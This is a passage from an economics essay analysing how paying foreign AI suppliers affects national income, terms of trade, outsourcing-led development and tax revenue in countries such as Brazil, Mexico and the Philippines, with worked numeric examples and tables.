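where *μₜ* and *μₙ* are the shares of revenue that exporters and local services pay to foreign AI suppliers. Solving for spending gives

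*E = (1 − μₜ)Yₜ / (γₜ + γₙμₙ)*

The model has no foreign borrowing, so spending equals national income. When local services use more foreign AI, the denominator of the fraction grows and income falls. When exporters use more, the numerator shrinks, but their output may grow enough to make up for it.

Levy Yeyati takes the shares for Brazil from its national accounts for 2014, before generative AI existed.

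| Brazil | Share of household spending | Share of revenue that pays for tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Traded goods and services | 36.4% | 58.3% |
| Local services open to AI | 35.4% | 49.4% |
| Human-only services | 28.3% | 57.6% |

Suppose Brazilian local services shift a little work to foreign AI and pay 1 abroad for it. Brazil must then export traded goods worth 1 more. Output of those goods hasn't risen, so residents must consume 1 less of them. Only 36.4 percent of residents' spending goes on traded goods, so their total spending must fall by 1/0.364, or 2.75. Lower wages account for 1.93 of that loss and lower profits for the rest. The 1.93 is calculated from the table by adding the traded spending share (0.364) to the two local spending shares, each multiplied by its task share (0.354 × 0.494 and 0.283 × 0.576), and dividing the total, 0.702, by 0.364.

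The country also gains because AI does more work for the same money. For a small handover, the gain per unit of spending on the task is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the human cost to the AI price. The country breaks even, in value added at constant prices, when that logarithm equals 1.93, so it gains only if AI costs less than 14.5 percent of what people cost. For exporters, the break-even logarithm is 0.417, the share of their revenue that doesn't pay for tasks, because lower costs let them produce and sell more. AI can then cost up to 66 percent of what people cost.

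These percentages are also the thresholds for the supplier share, because a supplier whose own costs are close to zero and which keeps 20 percent of the saving charges about 20 percent of the human cost. In Brazilian local services, further adoption lowers value added once the supplier keeps more than about 15 percent of the saving, however little the technology costs to run. The threshold in Brazil's export sector is about 66 percent. In Mexico, the thresholds are 17 percent for local services and 45 percent for exports. An accounting firm that pays a fee of 30 for work that used to cost 50 in wages pays 60 percent of the human cost, which is below the threshold for a Brazilian exporter but above it for a firm with local customers.

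The low threshold for local services rests heavily on one simplification. In the main model, firms spend a fixed share of revenue on each task, whatever its price. If AI costs a tenth of what a bookkeeper does, the firm buys ten times as much bookkeeping, and the same amount of money goes abroad. Real firms presumably don't want ten times as much bookkeeping. In an appendix, Levy Yeyati lets the mix of tasks respond to prices through a task elasticity, which is 1 in the main model. A lower value means that firms mostly pocket the saving, and a higher one that they shift their spending towards whatever has become cheap. His formula gives these limits for the Brazilian figures:

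| Task elasticity | AI price limit in local services, % of human cost | AI price limit for exporters, % of human cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26 | 68 |
| 1 (main model) | 14.5 | 66 |
| 2 | No price is low enough | 58 |

The limit for exporters barely changes, but the limit for local services changes a lot, rising to about 0.34 if the mix of tasks is nearly fixed, as in the accounting example. The estimate of 0.15 for local services is therefore much less certain than the 0.66 for exporters, although adoption remains riskier in local services in every case.

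### How much exporters would have to grow

The same equation shows how much exporters' output must grow to keep national income unchanged. If AI takes over a quarter of the tasks in local services, the AI's suppliers receive 0.25 × 0.494, or 12.35 percent, of those services' revenue. Multiplying this by the ratio of the two spending shares (0.354/0.364) gives the required growth, 12 percent. If exporters also hand over a quarter of their tasks, they keep 1 − 0.25 × 0.583, or 85.4 percent, of their revenue, so their output must grow to 1.12/0.854 times its original level, an increase of 31 percent.

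| Who hands a quarter of tasks to AI | Growth needed in Brazil | Growth needed in Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Local services only | 12% | 10% |
| Exporters only | 17% | 5% |
| Both | 31% | 16% |

Whether exporters can grow that much depends on how far AI cuts their costs. If both sectors adopt AI in Brazil, exporters reach 31 percent growth when AI costs them no more than 46 percent of what human workers would. Mexico needs only half as much growth, but AI there would have to cost less than 10 percent of what human workers would. In the accounts, most of its exporters' income goes to capital, which the model holds fixed, so output barely responds to cheaper labour. A fall in export prices would make all these requirements harder to meet.

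If only local services adopt AI, exporters have no new reason to expand. At the wage floor, income in Brazil then falls by 10.7 percent and paid hours by 13.7 percent, whatever AI costs. Consumption does depend on the price of AI, because cheaper AI makes local services cheaper.

| AI price, % of human cost | National income | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10.7% | +2.1% |
| 16 | −10.7% | about 0 |
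| 50 | −10.7% | −4.8% |

Levy Yeyati measures income in traded goods, which is roughly like measuring it in dollars, so residents' income can fall while their consumption rises. They spend all their income, and their consumption is that income adjusted for local prices. A country in the first row is poorer in dollars, but on average its people can buy slightly more than before. People who have dollar debts or buy imported cars will still feel the loss, though, and many of those whose jobs disappeared will consume less.

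These results for Brazil combine the economic structure in the 2014 accounts with scenarios for the number of tasks handed over, the suppliers' costs and the supplier share, so they don't measure its economy today. Levy Yeyati points out that the available indicators can't supply these three values. For example, Anthropic classified 77 percent of a sample of conversations through its API as automation, but the sample covers only people already using its AI, and nobody has handed over most of the work in a country's economy. The local services threshold for the two countries ranges from 0.14 to 0.28, depending on the year and industry classification used.

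### Foreign owners inside the country

Both models assume that residents own all the domestic businesses that use AI. *Foreign Ownership and the Theory of Trade and Welfare* (Brecher and Bhagwati, 1981) adapts standard trade theory to countries where foreigners own some of the productive inputs. In such countries, domestic income can rise while national income falls, because only domestic income includes what the foreign-owned inputs earn.

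Cheaper foreign AI can raise a country's GDP while lowering its national income. For example, a foreign-owned call centre that pays wages of 70 and earns a profit of 30 adds 100 to GDP and 70 to national income. AI then lets it serve more customers with fewer people. After paying for the AI, its value added is 110, made up of 40 in wages and 70 in profit. The workers it let go all find other jobs, which pay 25 in total. GDP has risen from 100 to 135, but national income has fallen from 70 to 65. If residents had owned the call centre, national income would have risen by the full 35.

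Foreign ownership of exporters also makes AI fees harder to cover. If foreigners own half the capital of Brazil's exporters, about 21 percent of exporters' revenue already leaves the country as profit, and the AI fees come out of the remaining 79 percent. If both sectors hand a quarter of their tasks to foreign AI, exporters have to grow by 37 percent to keep national income steady, compared with 31 percent if residents owned all the capital.

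### How realistic the assumptions are

Levy Yeyati's most severe results depend on wages being unable to fall. If wages can fall, displaced workers find other jobs by accepting lower pay, and any use of AI that saves costs raises value added at constant prices, as the textbook theorem predicts. Levy Yeyati reruns his scenarios with a wage floor 25% or 50% below the initial wage. This shifts the range of supplier shares at which consumption falls, and in some cases consumption doesn't fall.

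A hard wage floor seems unrealistic for Latin America. Montes-Rojas and colleagues cite estimates that more than two-thirds of workers in Bolivia, Peru and Honduras are informal, and few of them can afford to turn down work because it pays badly. The floor is more plausible for office workers with savings or unemployment benefits, who may hold out for something close to their old salary. Without a floor, there is still damage, but it comes through lower pay instead of lost hours.

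Even if wages fall far enough for everyone to find work, many people may end up doing much less valuable work. For Latin America, Montes-Rojas and colleagues report estimates by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank that 2 to 5 percent of jobs face a serious risk of automation, while 8 to 14 percent could become more productive. A scenario in which AI takes a quarter of all tasks looks extreme compared with these estimates, but they date from 2024, when AI could do far less, so they are a poor guide to how many people will need new jobs over the next decade.

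Where displaced workers would go matters as much as how many there are. Formal jobs are more exposed to AI than informal ones, so displaced workers in a poorer country would probably leave the better part of the labour market. The Center for Global Development contrasts a study in which AI helped novice and low-skilled workers the most with another in which AI replaced human job interviewers and let firms hire and keep more staff in other roles. It argues that a country with many formal jobs can absorb both effects, but that where the labour market is split, a protected minority gets the gains and everyone else bears the losses.

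The gains seem narrow so far. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, tracked use of Anthropic's models across countries from January 2025 to February 2026. In developing economies, a small group of professionals accounted for nearly all the value. This also means that AI has hardly reached most of the work there, either to help or to harm it.

**Supplier power.** If suppliers compete hard, the supplier share is close to zero, fees are close to cost, and most of the pessimistic results disappear, except the fall in dollar income when local services adopt AI. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that this is happening, since open-weight models limit what the leading companies can charge. It compares MiniMax M2.5, the most used Chinese model, at $1.15 per million output tokens (the chunks of text in which suppliers meter AI use),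 with Claude Opus 4.6 at $25. The comparison only partly supports the argument, because if customers willingly pay about 22 times as much for a better model, the cheaper one only loosely limits its price.

Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that competition could weaken later, leaving a few large suppliers in control of the market, because large suppliers have lower costs per customer and can spread one model over many uses. In Levy Yeyati's model, the main supplier's bargaining power depends on the price at which a buyer could switch to a rival, including the cost of moving. As long as a rival's offer is cheap enough, the main supplier can't take advantage of human workers costing far more or being harder to find when the contract comes up for renewal.

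Nobody has measured the supplier share directly, but it can be estimated roughly. Fan and Nguyen give an indicative figure of $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of GDP, for the value of the working time that AI currently saves. The annualised revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned earlier total about $105 billion, or 4 percent of that value. Counting other suppliers would raise the percentage, and the revenue figures are more recent than the usage data. Still, it is well below the 14.5 percent limit for Brazilian local services. But much of the saved time belongs to people who still have their jobs and could do without AI if it became expensive.

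Levy Yeyati's model holds domestic capital fixed, so exporters can't build new factories or offices, which limits how much they grow when AI cuts their costs. To test this assumption, he replaces the Mexican capital share with estimates of how US manufacturers' supply responds to prices, and Mexican exporters then respond much more strongly. If both sectors hand over a quarter of their tasks to AI, national income doesn't fall as long as AI costs exporters less than 52 to 69 percent of what human labor would cost. With the original figures, AI had to cost less than 10 percent. The threshold is therefore very sensitive to this one parameter, and US manufacturers may be a poor guide to Mexican exporters.

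For local services, the 14.5 percent limit in Brazil doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on the exporters' capital. Over a longer period, firms can also invest. In the model of Montes-Rojas and colleagues, cheaper AI raises investment and output more when it complements formal workers than when it replaces them. New investment should help meet the export requirement, provided residents fund it. If foreign investors fund it, the extra exports also have to cover the profits paid to them.

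## Terms of trade: the price of imported AI and the price of exports

Exporters can invest, hire and sell more and still earn less abroad if their prices fall. Levy Yeyati's calculation of export growth for Brazil and Mexico assumes that export prices don't fall. A country's terms of trade are the price of its exports divided by the price of its imports. Cheaper foreign AI improves them, because AI is an import. But that AI can also do work that the country sells to foreigners, which lowers the price of its exports.

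Suppose a country sells 100 million hours of office work a year to foreign clients at $10 an hour. It spends $50 million of the proceeds on foreign AI and the rest on food, fuel and machinery. Then the price of AI halves, and clients who can now hand some of the work to AI will pay only $9 an hour for the country's office work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hours sold abroad, millions | 100 | 100 |
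| Price per hour | $10 | $9 |
| Export earnings, $ million | 1,000 | 900 |
| Cost of the same amount of AI, $ million | 50 | 25 |
| Left for other imports, $ million | 950 | 875 |

The country saves $25 million on AI and loses $100 million on exports, so its terms of trade worsen by about 8 percent. The gain from cheaper AI is somewhat larger if firms respond by using more of it, but exports here are 20 times as large as AI imports, so a 2.5 percent fall in the export price would cancel the $25 million saving.

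When the price falls, everyone works the same hours for less money. If clients instead bought 10 million fewer hours at the old price of $10, earnings would also fall by $100 million, but the people who worked those hours could do something else.

The loss in this example does not depend on the supplier share or on who owns the AI. The price of office work would fall just as far if the AI were free. The country could ban AI at home and still lose the $100 million, because the clients decide whether to use AI.

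### Older arguments about who gains from trade

Economists had a similar argument about raw materials such as copper and coffee. The Prebisch-Singer thesis holds that the price of raw materials tends to fall relative to that of manufactures over the long run (Toye and Toye, *The Origins and Interpretation of the Prebisch-Singer Thesis*, 2012). Raúl Prebisch and Hans Singer both published it in English in May 1950.

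Prebisch (1950), in *The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems*, accepted the logic of specialisation but disputed the assumption behind it that technical progress benefits everyone, through lower prices or higher incomes. If productivity grows faster in factories than on farms, manufactures should get cheaper relative to food, and a farming country should get its share of the progress by trading. The price data of the time showed the reverse. The industrial countries had kept their productivity gains as higher incomes, and Prebisch concluded that Latin America had to industrialise to get a share. He didn't want it to export less, since exports paid for the machinery industry needed.

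Singer (1975), in *The Distribution of Gains between Investing and Borrowing Countries*, a reprint of his 1950 article, stressed how deeply changes in trade affect the incomes of poor countries. His best-known argument is about foreign-owned mines and plantations in poor countries, which had little connection to the local economy. The investing country received the profits and most of the follow-on business and skills. Higher productivity in these enclaves gave foreign buyers cheaper raw materials, while higher productivity in rich countries' factories raised the incomes of their own workers and owners.

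Jagdish Bhagwati argued in 1958 that a country can become poorer by producing more, which he called immiserizing growth. Suppose the office workers in the example learn to do 120 million hours' worth of work in 100 million hours, but clients will buy the extra work only if the price drops to $8. Export earnings then fall from $1,000 million to $960 million. This can happen only if the country sells enough to move the world price and clients don't buy much more of the service when it gets cheaper. Few countries are that large in any market, but the same thing can happen when many countries expand the same export at once.

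Later price data support the Prebisch-Singer thesis only partly. Grilli and Yang (1988) found that the prices of primary commodities fell by about 0.5 percent a year relative to manufactures between 1900 and 1986, or about a third in total. Harvey, Kellard and colleagues (2010) studied 25 commodities, some with price records going back to the seventeenth century, and found a significant downward trend in 11 of them over at least part of the period. Commodity prices also swing so widely that the result depends on where a series starts and ends. ECLAC, the UN commission for which Prebisch wrote, notes in its guide to the thesis that these swings can hide a deterioration that grows from one cycle to the next. Price indices also tend to miss improvements in manufactured goods, and so exaggerate how much worse off commodity exporters have become.

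### Two models of labour-saving technology

The modern version of the argument is about labour. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, model a world that produces its output *Y* from capital *K* (including the skills of trained workers) and unskilled labour *L*:

*Y = K^α L^(1−α)*

A poor country in this world owns only labour. It sells labour-intensive goods, such as simple textiles, and buys consumption goods in return. Its terms of trade are what one more unit of labour adds to world output:

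*terms of trade = (1 − α)Y/L*

A new technology lets capital take over some of labour's tasks, which raises *α*. World output *Y* grows, which helps the country, but labour's share (1 − *α*) shrinks, which hurts it. Which effect is larger depends on how much capital the world has per worker. If *α* rises from 0.40 to 0.45, the formulas give these results:

| World capital per worker (model units) | World output | Poor country's terms of trade |
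|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3.5% | −5.1% |
| 8 | +11.0% | +1.7% |

When capital is plentiful, labour limits output, so saving some of it raises output enough for everyone to gain. For a small change in *α*, this happens above about 5.3 units of capital per worker. Below 1 unit, firms wouldn't adopt the technology. Between these levels, they adopt it and the poor country loses income, though the world as a whole gets richer.

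Countries that own some capital can lose too. For the first row of the table, the paper's formula implies that a country loses from a small step in this direction if its capital per worker is below 46 percent of the world average. Its government can't make up the loss by taxing the winners, because they live in other countries. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution exists to make winners compensate losers across borders.

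These thresholds show that the loss is possible but give little indication of how likely it is. The units of capital are arbitrary, so we can't match a country's actual capital stock to a row of the table. The loss may also be temporary. Higher returns encourage people to accumulate more capital, and in the two-factor model this eventually leaves workers better off than before, as long as the normal return on capital doesn't change. Korinek and Stiglitz then add a third factor in fixed supply, such as land or natural resources. If it is scarce enough, its owners can take all the long-run gains, and labour loses permanently.

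*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, an IMF working paper by Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), also finds a permanent loss, but through a different mechanism. Its model has a rich region and a poor one, and uses "robots" to stand for all new technology that replaces workers. The paper compares the two economies before and after the robots' productivity doubles. The rich region gains more even when both make the same product, because its high wages had already led firms to use more robots. The poor region's GDP may also fall for a while as its savings flow abroad to pay for robots in the rich region. This fall overstates the harm to the poor region's residents, because they own what they have financed and can consume more later.

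The paper introduces the terms of trade by adding another product and dividing workers into skilled and unskilled. In the poor region 98 percent of workers are unskilled, compared with 70 percent in the rich one, so the poor region makes only the product that relies more heavily on unskilled labour. Robots replace unskilled workers and make skilled ones more productive. When the robots improve, unskilled wages and the price of the poor region's product fall, and investment there becomes less attractive. If robots can replace unskilled workers easily enough, the poor region's GDP falls permanently, and the rich region makes more of the poor region's product itself.

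According to a footnote in the paper, the price effect would be reversed if robots replaced skilled workers instead. This case is closer to today's AI, which is much better at office work than at sewing or picking fruit. The terms of trade of a country that exports clothing and food might therefore improve, at least until robots can do that work too. Countries that sell office work are most at risk, even though the people who do it are among the better educated at home.

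### The price of imported AI

The price of AI has fallen much faster than that of any commodity in the old debate. Quach and Huang report that the cost per token has dropped by more than 90 percent across models of different ability. They also cite a study that estimates quality-adjusted prices fell about 80 percent in two years, or by more than half a year on average. Prebisch complained that buyers in poor countries didn't share in the progress of industrial countries, but buyers of AI have done so thus far.

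Total spending has still risen. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew about sevenfold between June 2024 and February 2026. If quality-adjusted prices fell by 80 percent over roughly the same period, its customers were buying about 35 times as much AI. Spending rose because customers used more AI, so the increase is not evidence that the terms of trade have worsened.

The 80 percent figure probably overstates the benefit to exporters. When a model improves and its price stays the same, a quality-adjusted index records a price cut. But if all the world's call centres move to the better model, each has to buy it just to keep its clients, and competition may force them to pass most of the improvement on to clients.

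Prices could also stop falling. Four American companies received 96 percent of what businesses outside China spent on direct access to language models in 2025. Prices have kept falling despite this concentration because several developers have taken turns offering the best performance for the money. But the cost of training a leading model has doubled or tripled every year since 2016, according to research that Quach and Huang cite, and this makes it harder for new competitors to enter.

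### The price of outsourced services

The evidence on exports of office work is mostly about jobs, contracts and revenue. Prices appear only indirectly.

The best evidence on where the money goes is the study, mentioned earlier, of US companies that cut their spending on online contractors. These companies, among the earliest to adopt AI, kept most of the savings and paid AI suppliers little, so a contractor's home country can't recover its loss by negotiating lower AI fees or taxing AI companies.

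Freelance platforms provide limited evidence about prices. After ChatGPT's release, workers in occupations exposed to AI got about 2 percent fewer contracts and earned about 5 percent less. Earnings per contract therefore fell by about 3 percent, either because rates dropped or because the jobs got smaller. Demand for writing and translation fell much further, to between 20 and 50 percent below its earlier trend.

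The Philippines is the most closely watched case. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, around 20 percent more than in 2022. Yet the number of new job postings had fallen to less than half its 2022 peak by 2024. The two figures are compatible, because postings also reflect how often people change jobs and 2022 was an unusually busy year. *The Economist* reported in August 2026 that the industry was still growing. But its trade association has lowered its targets for 2028 considerably:

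| Target for 2028 | Original | Revised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, $ billion | 59 | 43.3–50.5 | −14% to −27% |
| Jobs, millions | 2.5 | 1.85–2.14 | −14% to −26% |
| Revenue per job | $23,600 | $23,400–23,600 | −1% to 0 |

The industry would employ slightly fewer people in 2028 than in 2025 at the low end, and 13 percent more at the high end, which would still be slower growth than in the previous three years. Quach and Huang treat the revision as a sign of what AI may do.

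The last row, calculated from the other two, shows that expected revenue per worker is much the same as planned. The association expects less work than it had planned for, and it cut its forecasts for revenue and jobs in the same proportion. The forecast contains no collapse in prices, but it also shows no sign that the industry will move into more valuable work than planned.

Even a small drop in export prices would cost the Philippines more than it could save on AI. If the industry earns $43.3 billion a year, almost all from clients abroad, a 1 percent price cut costs it $433 million. That is about as much as the whole country pays OpenAI, by the earlier estimate of $350 million to $583 million. Counting payments to other AI suppliers would somewhat narrow the gap between this loss and the possible savings. Foreign companies that own call centres would bear part of the loss, so in this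 one respect the enclaves Singer described protect the host country.

AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025), a commentary, forecasts that outsourced business processing in India will lose perhaps half a million jobs over three years. The revised Philippine targets imply 360,000 to 650,000 fewer jobs than planned, in a country with less than a tenth of India's population. However, the Indian forecast is about existing jobs, while the Philippine shortfall is mostly planned jobs that don't exist yet. Neither figure shows how many of the people affected would find equally good work elsewhere.

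### The threat to export-led development

Outsourcing matters to poor countries for more than the money it brings in now. South Korea, China and Taiwan grew rich by using cheap labour to make and sell simple manufactured goods, then moving on to more complex ones. AI Frontiers gives the example of a garment worker who earns $3 a day and competes with an American who earns $150. People in these countries who learned quality control or how to run a production line took those skills to other firms or started their own.

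Several countries have tried to follow the same path with office work instead of factory work. Kenya is launching a policy meant to create a million outsourcing jobs in five years, and Rwanda has been building internet infrastructure since 2013 to attract foreign firms. If AI does the routine work for less than a Kenyan worker, low wages no longer help a country enter the industry. The World Bank, in its *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*, warns of "premature deprofessionalization", in which the share of good white-collar jobs stops growing while a country is still poor. Most people would then be left with farming or low-skilled services.

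The damage may be greatest among beginners. In the United States, after adjusting for what was happening at each firm, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 percent lower relative to the least exposed. If outsourcing companies stop hiring beginners in the same way, fewer people will learn to manage projects or deal with difficult clients, which are skills a country needs to sell more advanced services.

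AI Frontiers extends the argument to factories, which increasingly need expensive automated equipment, and quotes experts who think Bangladesh could lose up to 60 percent of its garment jobs in 15 years. This is much more speculative, and AI Frontiers concedes that it's too early for concrete evidence of AI's effect on manufacturing.

### How exporters might gain

Exporters can use AI too. A call centre whose staff handle twice as many requests can charge less for each and still earn more, or take on complicated cases it used to turn away. Quach and Huang expect clients to automate the routine part of a job and keep fewer, more skilled people to check the results. Philippine employment has continued to grow, which suggests that AI hasn't made the industry uncompetitive.

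Bhagwati's argument applies here, however. One call centre can double its output without affecting the world price, but if those in the Philippines, India and Kenya all do so at once, demand may not grow enough to keep the price from falling. In the earlier example, 20 percent more work brings in more money only if the price stays above $8.33. Demand may well be strong enough for that, since cheaper services attract new customers, such as a small shop that never had a telephone helpline but might now pay for one. But those customers can also buy the AI directly. Offering better services is less risky than offering more of the same ones, because it doesn't add to the supply of routine work.

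Countries that export inputs AI needs are in a stronger position. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* argues that a country can benefit, or at least keep some leverage, by dominating a single input, even if it doesn't lead in AI. Japanese firms, for example, hold 88 percent of the world market for the machines that coat and develop silicon wafers. A rush to build data centres raises demand for such products, and it should also raise their prices, since new factories take years to build. The computer parts that Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand export face more competition, so higher sales may not improve those countries' terms of trade.

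The outlook for exporters of energy and minerals is mixed. In Korinek and Stiglitz's three-factor model, automation that replaces labour with capital raises the earnings of resource owners in the short run. But AI may also help the world use fewer resources, in which case an oil exporter could lose badly while a seller of rare earth metals does well. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a forecast that data centres' electricity use could more than double by 2030, with the United States and China accounting for 80 percent of the growth. A country with cheap hydroelectric power can't export it to those markets, so it gains only if data centres are built on its own territory.

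Another reply is that poor countries have time. Their low wages make replacing people less profitable, and AI can do a smaller share of the work in their economies. Quach and Huang cite a study of job advertisements across many countries, which found that postings for the more vulnerable occupations fell by 5.8 percent relative to others in rich countries, and by less elsewhere. Governments of poor countries can see what goes wrong in richer ones before they face it themselves.

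However, slow adoption can widen the income gap between countries. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) notes that income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. The technology of the Industrial Revolution reached Mali so slowly that the gap grew, although Mali's poverty has other causes as well. Slow adoption also protects only jobs that serve local customers. A bookkeeper in Nairobi who works for Kenyan shops may have years to adjust, but one who works for a company in Chicago has only until that company decides to use AI.

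## What happens to tax revenue when foreign AI replaces wages

The Kenyan government taxes both bookkeepers' wages, so it loses that tax if AI replaces either of them. The overall effect on revenue depends on where the money goes when it is no longer paid as wages. If the shops in Nairobi switch to AI, their profits should rise, and Kenya can tax the increase. If the company in Chicago switches, the extra profit arises in the United States, and Kenya gets no extra tax to offset the lost wage tax.

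### From a taxed wage to a foreign fee

When a firm pays a resident one dollar in wages, it deducts the dollar as a cost and pays no corporate tax on it, because corporate tax falls on profit. The government instead taxes the wage through income tax and social security contributions (compulsory payments by workers and employers that fund pensions and benefits). If these add up to 35 percent, the government collects 35 cents.

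Now the firm has foreign AI do that work for 60 cents. It deducts the fee as a business cost, just as it deducted the wage. The other 40 cents become profit, and a profit tax of 20 percent brings in 8 cents. Unlike the wage, the fee isn't a resident's taxable income.

The supplier may make a large profit on the 60 cents, but the customer's country usually can't tax it. Under most tax treaties, a country may tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, such as an office or a branch. A company that sells AI over the internet doesn't need one. Even if it opens a local sales office, the country can tax only the office's profit from selling, which is often small. Most of the profit goes to whichever part of the group owns the software. Some governments get around this by charging such suppliers separate levies.

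Consumption taxes lose less revenue because they depend on where the customer is. The most common is value-added tax (VAT). A firm charges VAT on its sales, subtracts the VAT on its purchases, and pays the government the difference. With a VAT of 20 percent, an accounting firm that sells services worth 100 to local households owes 20. If it buys AI from abroad for 30, it typically declares VAT of 6 on the purchase and deducts the same 6, so it still owes 20. The government therefore still taxes the full value of the service, including the part that foreign AI produced. Many countries also make foreign suppliers charge VAT to households that subscribe to AI themselves, and households can't deduct it. But VAT revenue falls if the displaced bookkeepers spend less.

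### The example after tax

The accounting firm from the earlier example has sales of 100, wages of 70 and profit of 30, and AI replaces work that cost 50 in wages. Suppose the government takes 35 percent of labour income and 20 percent of profit. The 35 percent rate is realistic for a rich country, since income tax and social contributions average 34.9 percent of the cost of employing someone in the OECD, according to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*.

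| | Before AI | Fee of 5 | Fee of 30 | Fee of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | 24.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Tax on profit | 6.0 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| Total revenue | 30.5 | 22.0 | 17.0 | 13.4 |
| Released workers must earn, to restore national income | – | 5 | 30 | 48 |
| Released workers must earn, to restore revenue | – | 24.3 | 38.6 | 48.9 |

At a fee of 30, revenue falls from 30.5 to 17. To make up the missing 13.5, the displaced workers would have to earn about 38.6 (13.5/0.35) in other jobs. If they earn 35, the country is richer than before but its government collects less.

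More than half of the revenue would be lost even if residents owned the AI. Income of 50 has moved from wages, taxed at 35 percent, to profit, taxed at 20 percent, which costs the government 7.5. The remaining 6 is the profit tax it would have collected on the fee of 30 if a resident had earned it as profit. At a fee of 5, the shift from wages to profit still costs 7.5, but the outflow costs only 1. This is why the two hurdles are furthest apart when AI is cheap.

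A government can fix the first problem by changing its own tax laws. If the released workers find jobs that pay 30, national income is back at 100 and revenue is 27.5. Raising the profit tax from 20 to 26 percent would bring in the missing 3. The increase might drive some profits abroad, though a local accounting firm has fewer ways to move profits than a multinational. If the workers stay unemployed, the government has to raise 30.5 from an income of 70, so its average tax rate must rise from 30.5 to 44 percent. The dependency argument's claim about fiscal sovereignty is much more convincing in this case.

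Competition among firms that use AI can make the revenue loss worse. If rivals force the firm to cut its prices by 20, its profit drops back to 30 and revenue falls to 13. The released workers would then have to earn their full old wages of 50 to restore it. Customers save 20, but the government gets a share of that only when they spend it on something taxed. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, lists these untaxed consumer gains among the ways that AI erodes tax bases, along with the shift to lower-taxed profits and the loss of profits to companies based abroad.

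Informal work is a further problem for poorer countries. If the displaced workers end up in untaxed informal jobs, as in the Latin American model, revenue from wages and profits stays at 17 no matter how much they earn.

### Why the tax mix matters

Governments that raise the same amount in different ways lose very different amounts. In the table below, four governments each start with revenue of 30.5, and the firm then pays a fee of 30. To keep the sums simple, we assume all income is eventually spent on taxed goods and services.

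| Source of the original 30.5 | Revenue while released workers are idle | Change | Released workers must earn, to restore revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% on wages, 20% on profit | 17.0 | −44% | 38.6 |
| 15% on wages, 20% on profit, 14% on spending | 22.8 | −25% | 26.6 |
| 30.5% on spending | 21.4 | −30% | 30.0 |
| 10% on wages and profit, plus oil royalties of 20.5 | 27.5 | −10% | 30.0 |

The government that relies on taxing wages loses the most revenue. Revenue from a pure consumption tax follows national income exactly, so the two recover together. In the second row, revenue recovers before national income because the government taxes profit more heavily than wages, so it gains when income shifts from wages to profit. Oil royalties stay the same whether residents or foreign AI do the bookkeeping. Customs duties behave much like a consumption tax, since residents buy fewer imported goods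 as they become poorer.

Rich countries rely more on wages for tax revenue than on any other source. According to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025), member countries on average raised 25.5 percent of their 2023 tax revenue from social contributions, 23.7 percent from personal income tax, 31.3 percent from VAT and other consumption taxes, and 11.9 percent from corporate tax. Personal income tax also covers pensions, self-employment and investment income, but employees' pay supplied most of the revenue from this tax in all 29 countries that provided a breakdown.

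In middle- and low-income countries, taxes on goods and services bring in more than half of revenue on average. OECD's *Tax revenue context* also shows how much countries differ. Denmark gets over half its revenue from personal income tax, while Germany and France rely more on social contributions. The Maldives raises over two-thirds from taxes on goods and services, and Malaysia relies unusually heavily on corporate tax. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026), citing OECD figures, reports that corporate tax supplied an average of 17.3 percent of revenue across 135 jurisdictions in 2023, well above the average for OECD members.

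Poorer countries are less exposed to the loss of wage taxes, but they also have less tax revenue to fall back on. Tax revenue averaged 13 percent of GDP in low-income countries in 2023 and 19 percent in middle-income ones, compared with 31 percent in high-income ones. National averages can hide how much a government depends on particular workers. An outsourcing employee in Manila has a formal job and pays taxes that a street vendor doesn't, so losing a million outsourcing jobs would cost the Philippine government more than losing a million average jobs.

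In rich countries too, the tax lost depends on which workers AI displaces, because income tax rates usually rise with pay. In Ireland, the best-paid fifth of employees paid 76 percent of the income tax deducted from wages in 2025, according to the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Fiscal Assessment Report June 2026* (2026). The 35 percent rate in the example is too low if AI replaces senior accountants, and too high if it mostly replaces beginners, as the American employment figures suggest it does.

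Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, recommend moving from taxes on labour to taxes on consumption. They estimate that about three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from labour, counting tax on retirement income. In reply to the usual objection that consumption taxes hit poor people hardest, since they spend nearly everything they earn, they say a government can tax consumption progressively, for example by taxing the difference between a person's income and savings at rising rates. A country that imports its AI has another reason to consider the change, because a consumption tax applies to goods and services wherever the work behind them was done. But it doesn't bring back income that has gone abroad. In the table, the government that taxes only spending still loses 30 percent of its revenue while the released workers are idle.

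### The cost of supporting displaced workers

Tax revenue falls while more people need benefits. Suppose the government in the original example pays the released workers benefits worth 40 percent of their old wages, or 20. At a fee of 30, it collects 13.5 less in tax and spends 20 more, so its budget worsens by 33.5, which is more than the fee itself. Benefits don't lower national income, because they transfer money between residents, but the government still has to fund them.

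It could ask the firm's owners, who have gained from the AI. Whether their gain is large enough depends on the fee:

| | Fee of 5 | Fee of 30 | Fee of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | 8.5 | 13.5 | 17.1 |
| Benefits | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Total cost to the budget | 28.5 | 33.5 | 37.1 |
| Owners' gain after tax | 36.0 | 16.0 | 1.6 |

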